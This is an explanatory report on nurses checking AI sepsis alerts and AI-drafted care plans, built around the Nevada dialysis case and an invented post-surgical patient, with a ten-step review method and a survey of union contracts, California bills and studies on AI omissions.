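In sepsis, blood vessels widen and leak, so blood pressure falls and the organs get too little blood. Fluids help refill the vessels. Protocols often start with 30 milliliters per kilogram of body weight over three hours, or about two liters for a 70-kilogram person. People with healthy kidneys can usually pass the surplus as urine.

A person on dialysis may pass little or no urine, so surplus fluid stays in the body until the next session. It can collect in the lungs (pulmonary edema) and make breathing difficult. Mr. Hernandez also retains fluid, because his heart is failing, but his kidneys can still respond to a diuretic.

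Some dialysis patients with sepsis still need fluids, because untreated low blood pressure can be fatal. They usually get smaller amounts, with frequent checks on their breathing. The published facts don't support Scientific American's claim that the woman's condition demanded "the exact opposite" of what the tool pushed staff to do. Neither account gives her final diagnosis or outcome.

The catheter also made sepsis more likely, because bacteria can enter the bloodstream through it. Hart therefore had reason to question the fluids but not to dismiss the flag. The AI may have been right about the infection. The hospital's protocol linked the flag to fluids, and a more accurate sepsis model wouldn't have changed that, though an instruction to check for kidney or heart failure before giving the full dose might have.

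### How the check worked

Hart caught the problem because he examined the patient before starting the fluids. The catheter was easy to see, but he also had to know why it mattered for a patient about to receive a large infusion. A newer nurse might have recognized the catheter without being confident enough to refuse a direct instruction.

After Hart refused the protocol, the patient still needed treatment for dangerously low blood pressure. He couldn't prescribe dopamine himself, so he needed a physician, and one happened to be within earshot. Otherwise, the argument might have continued while her condition worsened, or Hart might have given in. A hospital could make this less dependent on luck by letting any nurse who objects to a protocol call a prescriber directly.

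Early treatment matters in sepsis, and the flag appeared before he had examined the woman, so any objection was bound to look like a delay. The charge nurse also relied on the flag to settle whether she could tolerate two liters of fluid, but it only estimates whether a patient has sepsis. Scientific American writes that nobody acted in bad faith, which is believable because following a sepsis protocol quickly is usually good care.

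Other hospitals require more checking between the alert and the treatment. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that policy there requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert from a central monitoring team. Mitchell estimates that about half are false alarms, and says that answering them takes nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Checking at the bedside is safer than treating automatically, but it takes up nursing time if the alerts are often wrong.

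### How much one case can prove

The evidence for the Nevada case is thin. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists a single report, names no developer for the sepsis system, and uses the article's publication date because nobody has given the event's date. Hart is the only named witness. Some retellings are also more dramatic than the original in *Scientific American*, which reports only that Hart believed the fluids could have caused a life-threatening complication. *AI Told a Nurse to Load a Dialysis Patient with Fluids*, for example, states that the patient "avoided a fatal complication".

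The larger problem is that people tend to hear about overrides that turned out well. A nurse who wrongly withheld fluids from a patient with sepsis would be unlikely to tell a reporter, and the hospital's lawyers would probably advise it to keep quiet. Hospital companies also choose which stories to publish. HCA Healthcare (2019) published one about a nurse whose own sepsis was caught with the help of the company's alert system. Neither that story nor the nurse's refusal described in this section shows how often alerts are right or how often nurses are right to reject them.

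Rejecting a correct alert can harm the patient. The American Medical Association describes a study of TREWS, another sepsis alert system. Among patients who had sepsis, those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner, after adjustment for how sick they were. Clinicians may confirm the most obvious cases fastest, so the alerts may not explain the whole difference, but a nurse who dismissed a correct one could still delay treatment.

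Hart's account is a good reason for a hospital to check whether its sepsis protocol accounts for dialysis patients. It isn't a reason to tell nurses to override alerts more often. To justify that, a hospital would need to compare outcomes for patients whose nurses overrode an alert with outcomes for those whose nurses complied.

### From an alert to a care plan

An AI-drafted care plan can contain the same kind of mistake. Mr. Hernandez's draft included an instruction to encourage him to drink three liters a day, which suits many patients but could harm him. As in Nevada, the nurse needs to examine the patient, know why the usual advice is unsafe, and involve a prescriber if the alternative requires an order.

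Nurses usually face less social pressure when they reject part of a draft care plan. Hart had to defy a colleague in an emergency, whereas a nurse can normally delete a line from a draft before anyone else sees it. Once the plan is in the record, a nurse on the next shift who disagrees with it may have to challenge the colleague who signed it, and may be told that the plan is settled.

Drafted care plans are harder to check in other ways. Hart had to assess only one proposed treatment, but a nurse reviewing a care plan can miss an unsafe line among many sensible ones. A missed line also wouldn't start an argument for a physician to overhear, as happened in Hart's case.

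Hart also caught an unsafe action, not an omission. If a care plan for the same woman had failed to mention her dialysis, the nurse would have had no instruction to refuse, and would have had to notice the catheter and realize that the plan needed a limit on fluids. The Nevada case therefore suggests that nurses can stop a dangerous instruction, but it offers little evidence about whether they would notice an omission.

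### Union contracts and employer policies

Hart's hospital says that AI doesn't supersede its staff's judgment, and Kaiser Permanente told Scientific American that decisions remain with its care teams. These statements could help a nurse in a dispute, but neither rules out discipline for overriding AI.

Some union contracts go further. Nurses in New York City won AI safeguards after a strike in early 2026, including in a deal for more than 4,000 nurses at NewYork-Presbyterian (Peltz, 2026). Contracts at Montefiore and Mount Sinai hospitals also contain AI safeguards (AJMC, 2026). WSWS (2026), a socialist news site that strongly criticizes the nurses' union, NYSNA, gives the most specific description. It reports that a nurse who disagrees with an AI recommendation may use their own clinical judgment, but that the agreement doesn't stop AI from eliminating nurses' jobs. NYSNA later won provisions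 to protect clinical judgment at a Brooklyn hospital.

Other contracts give nurses more say over which tools a hospital uses. At Mission Hospital in North Carolina, the 2024 contract requires union approval before the hospital uses AI, according to the union's account in Healthcare Brew's *Nurses are setting rules about AI in their contracts*. California Nurses Association's *Tentative Agreement Reached* describes a "central role" for University of California nurses in selecting, designing and validating new technology. The same deal extends "just cause" protection, under which an employer needs a fair reason to discipline someone, to all per diem nurses. The union's summary of the deal lists no separate right to override AI. The contract covers about 25,000 nurses, who ratified it in November 2025, according to National Nurses United's *UC registered nurses ratify contract*.

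Nurses at St. Rose Dominican have also had a union contract, through National Nurses United's agreement with the hospital's owner. The current agreement runs until June 2029. National Nurses United's *More than 13,500 nurses ratify four-year contract with CommonSpirit/Dignity Health* lists no AI clause among the agreement's highlights, although the agreement keeps all existing patient care and workplace protections.

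### Laws and bills

American lawmakers have proposed several protections for clinicians who override AI, but California's most direct proposal failed. The table draws on *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), a summary of the California bills by the law firm Holland & Knight, and on the texts of the U.S. Congress's *Right to Override Act* (2025) and the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804*.

| Measure | What it offers nurses | Status |
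|---|---|---|
| California AB 1979 | Health facilities must take reasonable steps to preserve clinicians' independent judgment when AI informs care | Signed in September 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| California SB 947 | Employers can't discipline or dismiss workers on the basis of software output alone | Signed in September 2026; takes effect July 1, 2027 |
| California AB 2575 | Protection from retaliation for following or overriding AI | Vetoed in September 2026 |
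| Federal Right to Override Act | Protection for clinicians' independent judgment when they override AI | Introduced in October 2025 and sent to a Senate committee; lapses in January 2027 unless passed |
| Illinois HB 4804 | AI decision support under a registered nurse's control | Introduced in the 2025–26 session |

AB 2575 would have done the most for a nurse in Hart's position. The California Legislature's *CA AB2575* would have required employers to tell staff in writing that they could override AI when the standard of care or the law required it. According to the California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Health Care Services* (2026), the bill would also have stopped developers from escaping liability by blaming a health worker for failing to override the AI.

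The California Hospital Association's *Vote NO on AB 2575* (2026) argued that overrides without review or supervision could harm patients. The association also warned in its bill tracker that the bill would prevent hospitals from taking action against a worker even when a patient was harmed. But the May version banned only retaliation based "solely" on the override or reliance, and it left clinicians' duty to meet the standard of care unchanged, so a hospital could arguably still have disciplined a nurse for careless treatment.

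Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill because he considered the "solely based on" test impractical and thought the labor commissioner, who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge standards of care. The test might also have protected nurses poorly, because a hospital that wanted to punish someone like Hart could have cited the delay or the tone of the argument as an additional reason.

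An earlier California bill, *CA AB858* (2021–22 session), would have fitted the Nevada case better in some respects. It covered clinical practice guidelines as well as health technology, so a nurse wouldn't have had to show whether the AI or the protocol was at fault. It also protected workers who only asked to override or discussed it with a supervisor. The patient's physician had to approve the override itself, which would be reasonable for withholding fluids in an emergency but excessive for correcting last week's weight in a care plan.

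AB 1979 will probably cover many care-planning tools in California. Sheppard's *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (2026) explains that the law applies to AI recommendations that aid decisions about the timing of care, diagnosis or treatment, but not to documentation that involves no professional judgment. The law therefore seems to cover a tool that proposes interventions, but may not cover one that only transcribes speech. Licensing boards can enforce the law, but neither law firm's summary describes a way for nurses to seek a remedy if their employer punishes them for an override.

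The California laws would not apply at a hospital in Nevada. Some states have laws that protect nurses who refuse to do something they reasonably believe would harm a patient, whether or not AI is involved. A nurse relying on one of these laws would need evidence of what they knew when they refused. In Hart's case, that would be a chart entry recording the catheter, his warning and the physician's order.

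## How to review an AI-assisted care plan before acting on it

Mrs. Doyle, an invented patient, is 82. She broke her hip in a fall at home, and surgeons repaired it two days ago. She also has heart failure, and her prescriber has limited her to 1.5 liters of fluid a day. At two o'clock this morning she tried to get out of bed because she thought she was in her own kitchen. The night nurse mentioned this at handover but didn't chart it. The nurse taking over finds this AI draft in the record:

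| Part of the draft | Text |
|---|---|
| Summary | Woman of 82, two days after hip surgery. Alert and oriented. |
| Pain | Acute pain. Goal: a score of 3 out of 10 or less. Ask for a score every four hours and give prescribed pain relief. |
| Mobility | Impaired physical mobility. Goal: mobility will improve. Help her to move about as tolerated. |
| Hydration | Risk of dehydration. Goal: she stays well hydrated. Encourage 2 to 3 liters of fluid a day. |
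| Falls | Risk of falls. Goal: no falls during this stay. Keep the bed low and the call bell within reach. |
| Wound | Risk of infection. Goal: no signs of infection at discharge. Check the dressing every shift. |

This plan would be passable for many people recovering from hip surgery, but its fluid target is dangerous for Mrs. Doyle, and it omits her most urgent problem.

### Ten steps and their support

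The nurse can review the draft in ten steps. In the table, a "rule" means a law, a regulator's standard or guidance, or a clinical guideline. Several of the rules come from Ontario's documentation standard and the guidance on it, so outside Ontario they may be only good practice. Nobody seems to have tested the ten steps together.

| Step | What it rests on |
|---|---|
| 1. Assess the patient and note the main problems before opening the draft | A rule for the assessment; experiments with mixed results for doing it first |
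| 2. Check identity, sources and dates | A rule on accuracy; reasoning for the method |
| 3. Test each diagnosis against the findings | A rule that records reflect the nurse's own assessment |
| 4. Search for omissions | A rule on completeness; reasoning for the method |
| 5. Check each intervention for contraindications, necessary orders and scope of practice | Rules |
| 6. Make the goals measurable and timed | Reasoning and nursing convention |
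| 7. Confirm the plan with the patient | A rule |
| 8. Accept, edit or reject each line | Reasoning |
| 9. Record the review | Regulators' advice; reasoning for the short form shown below |
| 10. Set a time to reassess | A rule that plans stay current; reasoning for the exact time |

### Before opening the draft

At 8 a.m. the nurse goes to Mrs. Doyle's bedside before opening the draft. Mrs. Doyle gives the wrong year and loses track of what she is saying halfway through a sentence. She winces when she moves her leg. She has had no bowel movement since the operation and drank only 900 milliliters yesterday. Her blood pressure drops from 128/70 lying down to 104/62 standing up.

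The nurse has to act on Mrs. Doyle's confusion without waiting for a care plan. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for the health service in England, lists hip fracture and being 65 or over as risk factors for delirium, a sudden disturbance of attention and thinking that often has a physical cause. When signs appear, NICE recommends that a competent practitioner use the 4AT, a short bedside test of alertness, orientation, attention and recent change. A score of 4 or more suggests possible delirium. Mrs. Doyle scores 6, so the nurse calls the prescriber at 8:20.

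The nurse then takes about a minute to jot down the main problems: new confusion, fluids and heart failure, pain, poor mobility with a risk of falling, and constipation. In the Spanish experiments, judging first improved people's initial judgments but did not clearly improve their final decisions, so the list will help only if the nurse goes back to it when the draft differs from it.

The list also contains information that the AI never had. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI note-taking, cites nursing research in which 50.5% of the patient problems raised in conversation were never recorded. Mrs. Doyle's night-time confusion is this kind of problem, and a nurse who skipped the handover and read only the chart would miss it too.

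### Sources, dates and diagnoses

The nurse first checks the name, date of birth and record number on the draft, in case the text belongs to another patient. Then the nurse looks for the source and date of each fact. For example, if "alert and oriented" comes from an admission assessment done three days ago, before the patient's surgery, that old entry probably explains why the draft has no diagnosis for confusion.

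To test a diagnosis, the nurse checks which of today's findings support it. The wincing supports acute pain, and the fall at home, the drop in blood pressure and the confusion support a risk of falls. The risk of dehydration also has some support, because 900 milliliters is very little. That diagnosis is reasonable, but the fluid target attached to it is unsafe. A nurse who deleted the whole line because of the target would remove a real problem from the plan.

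The nurse adds "Acute confusion" and leaves the medical diagnosis of delirium to a professional with the relevant expertise, as NICE recommends.

### Looking for what is missing

Omissions probably deserve the most review time. *One note in three* (2026) cites an audit of two AI scribes in which omissions made up 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. Physicians in *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* likewise added far more words to the AI's notes than they deleted. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians reviewed suggested omissions from 25 AI-written summaries of hospital stays and agreed on at least one meaningful missing item for 24 of the summaries.

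Those documents record what has already happened. A care plan also has to anticipate problems, so the AI has more to leave out.

Invented statements are rarer than omissions but can be worse. In research that O'Kane and colleagues cite, 44% of invented sentences were serious enough to change a patient's diagnosis or management, compared with 16.7% of omissions. Looking for omissions therefore can't replace checking sources.

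Rereading the draft is a poor way to find what it lacks. The nurse compares it with three other lists instead:

- The nurse's own list from the bedside shows that the draft has nothing on confusion or constipation.
- The current orders and medical problems show that it also lacks her heart failure and the 1.5-liter limit.
- A fixed ward list of common hazards, such as skin damage, choking, falls and infection, shows that it has nothing on pressure injuries. The nurse had forgotten these as well.

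The third list matters because an independent judgment can also have gaps. A ward could write such a list on a card in an afternoon, and it should be short enough for nurses to use every time.

### The fluid target and other interventions

The fluid target conflicts with a current order, which is enough reason to delete the target. The nurse doesn't need to decide whether the order is right, but the question is worth raising with the prescriber because the evidence on fluid limits is mixed.

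*Fluid restriction in patients with heart failure* (2026), a systematic review of four trials with 682 patients, found no significant difference in deaths or hospital stays for heart failure, but more distress from thirst among patients whose fluids were restricted. It concludes that the evidence doesn't support routine restriction. However, *Fluid restriction vs liberal intake in patients with heart failure* pooled nine trials with 1,271 patients and found a 46% lower risk of death with restriction, though this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range from 6% to 69%.

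Neither result supports 2 to 3 liters a day. In the FRESH-UP trial, researchers advised 504 people with chronic heart failure either to limit fluids to 1.5 liters a day or to drink freely. According to *The effect of a change in fluid intake advice on outcomes*, a later analysis of the trial, those who could drink freely reported drinking only about 1.8 liters a day. Safety outcomes didn't differ between the groups, but the trial can't show that another liter a day would be safe, especially for a confused woman two days after surgery.

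Mrs. Doyle may also be drinking too little. Dehydration can contribute to delirium, so NICE recommends encouraging people at risk to drink, and seeking advice if necessary for those with heart failure. The nurse asks the prescriber whether to keep the fluid limit and what intake would be too low. The prescriber keeps the limit for now, orders blood tests and asks for a call if Mrs. Doyle has drunk less than a liter by 8 p.m.

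The other interventions need a similar check. "Give prescribed pain relief" is within the nurse's authority, but the nurse should ask the prescriber to review the drugs, because opioids can cause both confusion and constipation. A laxative may need an order. "As tolerated" is a poor instruction for a nursing assistant, who might not know that the patient's blood pressure drops when she stands.

### A goal that can fail

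A goal like "Mobility will improve" is so vague that almost any result would meet it. NICE's *Quality statement 6* (2012, updated 2016) is a better starting point. Adults with a hip fracture should start rehabilitation by the day after surgery and have it at least once a day. A physiotherapist assesses them first, and other staff can support the exercises when the physiotherapist isn't there.

The minimum standard for mobilising a patient can be very low. *A closed loop audit analysing the number of patients who are mobilised* followed 50 patients in early 2026 and defined "mobilised" as "bottom off the bed" without a hoist. Mrs. Doyle met that standard yesterday, when she stood with a frame and took a few steps. The physiotherapist now suggests five meters with the frame and one helper, so the nurse writes that into the goal with a deadline of 4 p.m. tomorrow. The audit also recorded delirium,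 pain and low blood pressure as barriers to mobilising patients. Mrs. Doyle has all three, so the plan has to address them before anyone asks her to walk.

Confusion is harder to turn into a goal. Delirium can last for days, so meeting a target of "fully oriented by tomorrow" would depend mostly on luck. Staff do control the review of likely causes, so it is more sensible to set a deadline for that and a time to repeat the 4AT.

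### What Mrs. Doyle and her daughter add

Mrs. Doyle is clearer by mid-morning, so the nurse goes through the plan with her then, using short sentences. She agrees to the walking but says she hates being told to drink. With her permission, the nurse also talks to her daughter, who says her mother was never confused at home and normally wears hearing aids. The hearing aids are still in a bag in the locker.

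The draft doesn't mention the hearing aids, and the nurse had missed them too. NICE recommends making sure that people at risk of delirium have working hearing and visual aids. The patient may also have answered some questions wrongly because she couldn't hear them, so the nurse repeats the 4AT once the hearing aids are in. The patient scores 5, which still suggests delirium.

Patients have a right to take part in decisions about their care, which justifies this step even though nobody has measured how many errors it catches. If Mrs. Doyle had been too confused to follow the conversation, the nurse would have needed to apply local law on capacity and consent, and return when Mrs. Doyle was less confused.

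### The corrected plan

The nurse now decides on each line of the plan separately, because one line being sensible doesn't mean the next one is. This takes longer than an "accept all" button would.

| Part | Decision | Corrected text |
|---|---|---|
| Mental state | Reject | New confusion since 2 a.m. 4AT score 6 at 8:15, and 5 with hearing aids in. |
| Confusion | Add | Acute confusion. Goal: prescriber reviews likely causes by noon today. Repeat the 4AT at 8 a.m. tomorrow. Keep hearing aids in while she is awake and a clock in view. Tell her where she is at each contact. Daughter visits at 6 p.m. |
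| Hydration | Keep diagnosis, reject target | No more than 1.5 liters in 24 hours from all sources. Offer about 60 milliliters at each contact while she is awake, and record it. Call the prescriber if the total is under 1 liter at 8 p.m. Weigh her every morning. |
| Mobility | Edit | Goal: walks five meters with a frame and one helper by 4 p.m. tomorrow. Practice at least once a day. Check blood pressure lying and standing first, and stop if she is dizzy. |
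| Pain | Edit | Keep the goal of 3 out of 10. Also watch for wincing or guarding, because she may not give a reliable score. Ask the prescriber to review her pain relief. |
| Falls | Edit | Keep the bed low. Don't rely on the call bell. Offer the toilet before she settles, and look in every hour overnight without waking her. |
| Bowels | Add | Goal: a bowel movement by tomorrow evening. Ask the prescriber about a laxative today. |
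| Skin | Add | Goal: skin stays intact. Check heels and lower back every shift, and help her to change position. |
| Wound | Accept | Unchanged. |

The 60-milliliter drinks are based on the British Geriatrics Society's suggestion to offer people with delirium small sips at each contact. Twenty-five of these drinks would reach her fluid limit, so staff also have to count what she drinks with meals and tablets.

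The nurse doesn't have to write a paragraph about each line. A note could record the sources used and the changes that matter:

"9:40 a.m. I checked the AI draft against my 8 a.m. assessment and current orders, and with the patient and her daughter. I removed a fluid target of 2 to 3 liters, which conflicts with the 1.5-liter limit, and an outdated statement that she is oriented. I added confusion, bowels and skin to the plan. The prescriber is aware."

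This is far shorter than Alberta's model entry for a single AI suggestion, but a later reader can still see what the nurse did. If local rules require the tool's name or the patient's consent, the nurse adds them.

Last, the nurse sets a time to review the plan again. NICE recommends checking people in hospital for signs of delirium at least daily. Mrs. Doyle's confusion came on at night, so the nurse chooses 8 p.m. today, when the fluid total is due and before the next night starts. Breathlessness, sudden weight gain, a new order or unusual sleepiness should prompt an earlier review. Sleepiness is easy to mistake for rest, and NICE warns that staff often miss the quiet form of delirium, in which people become withdrawn and slow.

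### NAVIGATE-AI and NAIL-G

Two groups of researchers published frameworks for nurses' use of AI in 2026. *NAVIGATE-AI Nursing Framework* (Alqaisi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) offers a seven-part memory aid for the bedside: navigate AI outputs critically, understand their limits, recognize accountability, safeguard the patient, evaluate the evidence, apply clinical judgment and integrate AI literacy. The initials spell NURSE-AI, the framework's original name, which the researchers dropped after finding that another publication had used it.

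Much of this fits the ten steps. Nurses compare the output with their own assessment, check it against current guidelines, override it when clinical signs contradict it, and document AI-assisted decisions. But none of the suggested bedside actions is to look for a problem the AI has left out, so a nurse could follow all seven parts, catch the 2 to 3 liters, and still leave Mrs. Doyle's confusion out of the plan.

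The researchers built the framework from 14 publications, 11 of which were reviews. They asked 31 nursing and healthcare professionals, mostly in Jordan, to rate how relevant each of its seven parts was. On average, 78% rated a part relevant or highly relevant, below the target of 90%. Only three parts reached the separate target of 78% for a single part: navigating outputs critically, safeguarding the patient and applying clinical judgment. Among respondents with expertise in AI or nursing informatics, the average was slightly lower, at 75%. Alqaisi and colleagues state that the framework is not a validated clinical decision rule, and they didn't test whether nurses who use it make better decisions.

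*NAIL-G* (Ibrahim, Shahrour and colleagues, 2026) has been tested even less, and nobody had tried it in a course or on a ward when it was published. It draws on 14 frameworks and guidance documents, which one researcher selected and co-authors reviewed. Its five domains cover tools, safety, ethics, equity, and scholarship and governance, and it is mainly meant for designing courses and policies.

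Its safety domain is nonetheless closer to a review procedure. Before using a tool, the nurse confirms its purpose and whether the employer has approved it. Afterwards, the nurse checks the output against guidelines, policies and patient data, documents the AI's role and reports hazards. The check on purpose and approval belongs before step 1, and a hospital should do it once for everyone. Ibrahim and colleagues also propose measures for managers, such as the share of AI-assisted documents with a completed safety checklist. That measure is weak because a nurse can tick a box without checking anything.

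### Matching the check to the risk

Checking every word equally takes time away from the lines that could harm a patient. *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026) describes an "accountability paradox" in a pilot of AI-drafted reports, where professional responsibility required complete verification even though the AI was highly accurate. The paper argues for verifying selectively while keeping accountability intact.

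The nurse can sort the lines of a care plan by how much harm an error would cause and whether anyone would notice the error before it caused harm.

| How to check | Typical lines |
|---|---|
| Against the patient and current orders, every time | Fluids, drugs, oxygen, allergies, swallowing, mental state, limits on putting weight on a leg, any task for an assistant |
| Against what the nurse already knows of the patient | Routine wound checks, comfort measures, how often to repeat stable observations |
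| One reading | Standard labels, background explanations, layout |

Nurses should still read every line that gets a light check. They should sort lines by the harm an error could cause rather than by the confidence the software reports, which can be high even when the data is old. A problem missing from the plan has no line to sort, so nurses still need to do the full three-list search for every patient.

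Before a hospital moves some lines to a lighter check because the tool nearly always gets them right, it needs more evidence than one good month. Lijo (2026) calculates in *Counting the Bandages* that reviewers need about 300 audited outputs in a row without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. A new version of the model would arguably restart the count.

### When to ask someone else

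Most plans don't need a second reviewer. A second review is worth the time when an error could cause serious harm and the first nurse is either unsure, working in an unfamiliar specialty, or in disagreement with the draft about something they can't settle at the bedside. Even experts showed only poor to moderate agreement when they scored plans independently in a study in Xi'an, so a second nurse may well judge the plan differently.

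The second reviewer should see the patient before hearing the first nurse's view. Asking "What would you worry about with Mrs. Doyle?" might have prompted the reviewer to mention the hearing aids, while "Does this look all right to you?" encourages the reviewer to agree.

A colleague's agreement doesn't replace an order, though. If Mrs. Doyle's nurse and a colleague both thought the fluid limit was wrong, the nurse would still have to raise it with the prescriber.

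A second AI system can review the draft at low cost and at any time, but it may miss omissions. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and had several AI systems review the papers. The best system caught 71 errors, and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. This result suggests using a second AI as an extra check on what the draft contains and leaving the search for omissions to the nurse, though Litvak didn't count false alarms or test care plans.

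### What the employer has to supply

**Time.** O'Kane and colleagues report that clinicians in simulations needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit an AI-drafted note. At that rate, a nurse with five new plans would need more than 20 minutes, not counting bedside assessments. Employers should time the whole review on their own wards before cutting hours, and include complex cases like Mrs. Doyle's as well as simple ones.

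Each fact in the draft should link to its source and show the date, so that a nurse can spot a three-day-old "alert and oriented" entry without searching. Lijo's model of checking predicts that fewer errors get through when they are quicker to find, whereas a more accurate AI mainly saves time until it is good enough to need no checking. These predictions are not findings about nurses.

Tools could also flag what a draft has left out. In *CARE* (2026), three clinicians reviewed AI summaries with and without such flags. With the flags, all three covered more of the omissions and highlighted more themselves. This is encouraging, but the study is too small to be conclusive. Flags also take time to check. *OmitEHR* put forward 250 possible omissions, including 109 that neither of the two clinicians thought were meaningful.

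Mrs. Doyle's nurse has fixed one plan, but the same tool may be recommending 2 to 3 liters to other people with heart failure. Alqaisi and colleagues recommend giving nurses a clear way to report faults and override the AI without fear of reprisal, and tracking overrides and near misses. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest measuring how long the organization takes to act on a report. This is more useful than counting reports, because the count can rise either when the tool gets worse or when nurses begin to trust the reporting process.

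**Audits with planted errors.** Ordinary audits are a good start, but they count only the errors that reviewers notice, so a hospital also needs to plant some errors itself. In the ordinary audit reported in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians checked 356 of 7,545 AI notes for accidental inclusions, omissions, inventions and bias, and rated each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected.

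*EduPanel* (2026) tested how well experts catch AI errors, using ratings of teaching videos rather than care plans. Researchers planted errors in AI ratings and asked experts whether they agreed with the ratings. The experts caught 44% of the planted errors, including 55% of the largest but only 29% of the smallest, and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. They revised their own ratings at similarly low rates when the AI was wrong (21%) and when it was right (17%), so some experts evidently doubted an AI rating without changing their own.

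A hospital could adapt the method as follows:

1. Build mock patient records in a training system. A planted error should never go into a live chart, where somebody might act on it.
2. Draft plans from them and plant one known error in some, including omissions and outdated facts. Leave the other plans sound, to measure false alarms.
3. Give nurses the mock chart, a colleague who plays the patient, and the same amount of time they would have on the ward.
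4. Count an error as caught only if the nurse corrects the plan.
5. Report results by kind of error and by ward, and don't use them to discipline anyone.

If nurses caught most invented allergies but few missing risks, the hospital would know to improve the hazard list. If they did much better with ten minutes than with four, the hospital would have a review time to put in the staffing plan.

Employers should also be careful how they advertise a tool's accuracy. Lijo had an AI reviewer check AI-drafted briefs against company filings. When he told the reviewer that the drafter made a tenth as many errors as it really did, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and wrong figures got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. People may not behave like that model, but a claim of "99% accurate" in training materials is unlikely to make a tired nurse check more.

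### Two objections about time

Some nurses and managers will object that a review this thorough cancels the time the AI saved. The evidence is divided. *Application of artificial intelligence tools and clinical documentation burden* pooled 17 studies that counted editing time and found that documentation was still significantly faster with AI. But the results varied widely, and their pattern suggests that studies with less favorable findings may be missing. In *Beyond Time Saved*, a commentary on research in long-term care, nurses' self-reported documentation time fell by about 31 minutes, while time spent reviewing entries rose from 0.82 to 1.47 minutes.

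Other results are less favorable. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* found no significant difference in editing time between 164 emergency clinicians' AI-assisted notes and their ordinary ones (medians of 19.2 and 18.4 minutes). Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that physicians may spend longer editing AI-drafted replies than they would writing their own.

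An AI draft doesn't always save time. Mrs. Doyle's nurse left only the wound line unchanged, so the draft probably saved very little. If a draft takes longer to check than the plan would take to write, the nurse should write the plan. But much of the review isn't extra work. Even without the AI, the nurse would have had to assess Mrs. Doyle, talk to her daughter and call the prescriber.

Skipping checks can also lose more time than it saves. Lijo divides the minutes saved per task by the extra errors per task to find the break-even point, in minutes per error. If skipping the full review saved five minutes per plan and let through one extra serious error in every 100 plans, it would save time overall only if each error took less than 500 minutes to put right. Fluid on the lungs or a second broken hip would take far more staff time than that, before counting the harm to the patient. In the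 same model, overestimating the AI's reliability tenfold can cause nearly five times as much loss as underestimating it tenfold, so it is better to err towards checking too much.

The opposite objection is that a quick read and a signature are enough, because current drafts are good, nurses are experienced, and colleagues on later shifts will notice mistakes. This is partly true. An experienced nurse who knew about the heart failure would probably question "2 to 3 liters" within seconds. Reviewing visible text can also be very effective. O'Kane and colleagues cite a study of speech-recognition notes in which human review cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%.

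But the quick read only checks what the draft includes. Nothing in the draft would have prompted the nurse to think about Mrs. Doyle's confusion, and "alert and oriented" would have suggested there was nothing to look for. The night shift couldn't be counted on to notice either, since the last night nurse had seen the confusion and left it out of the chart.
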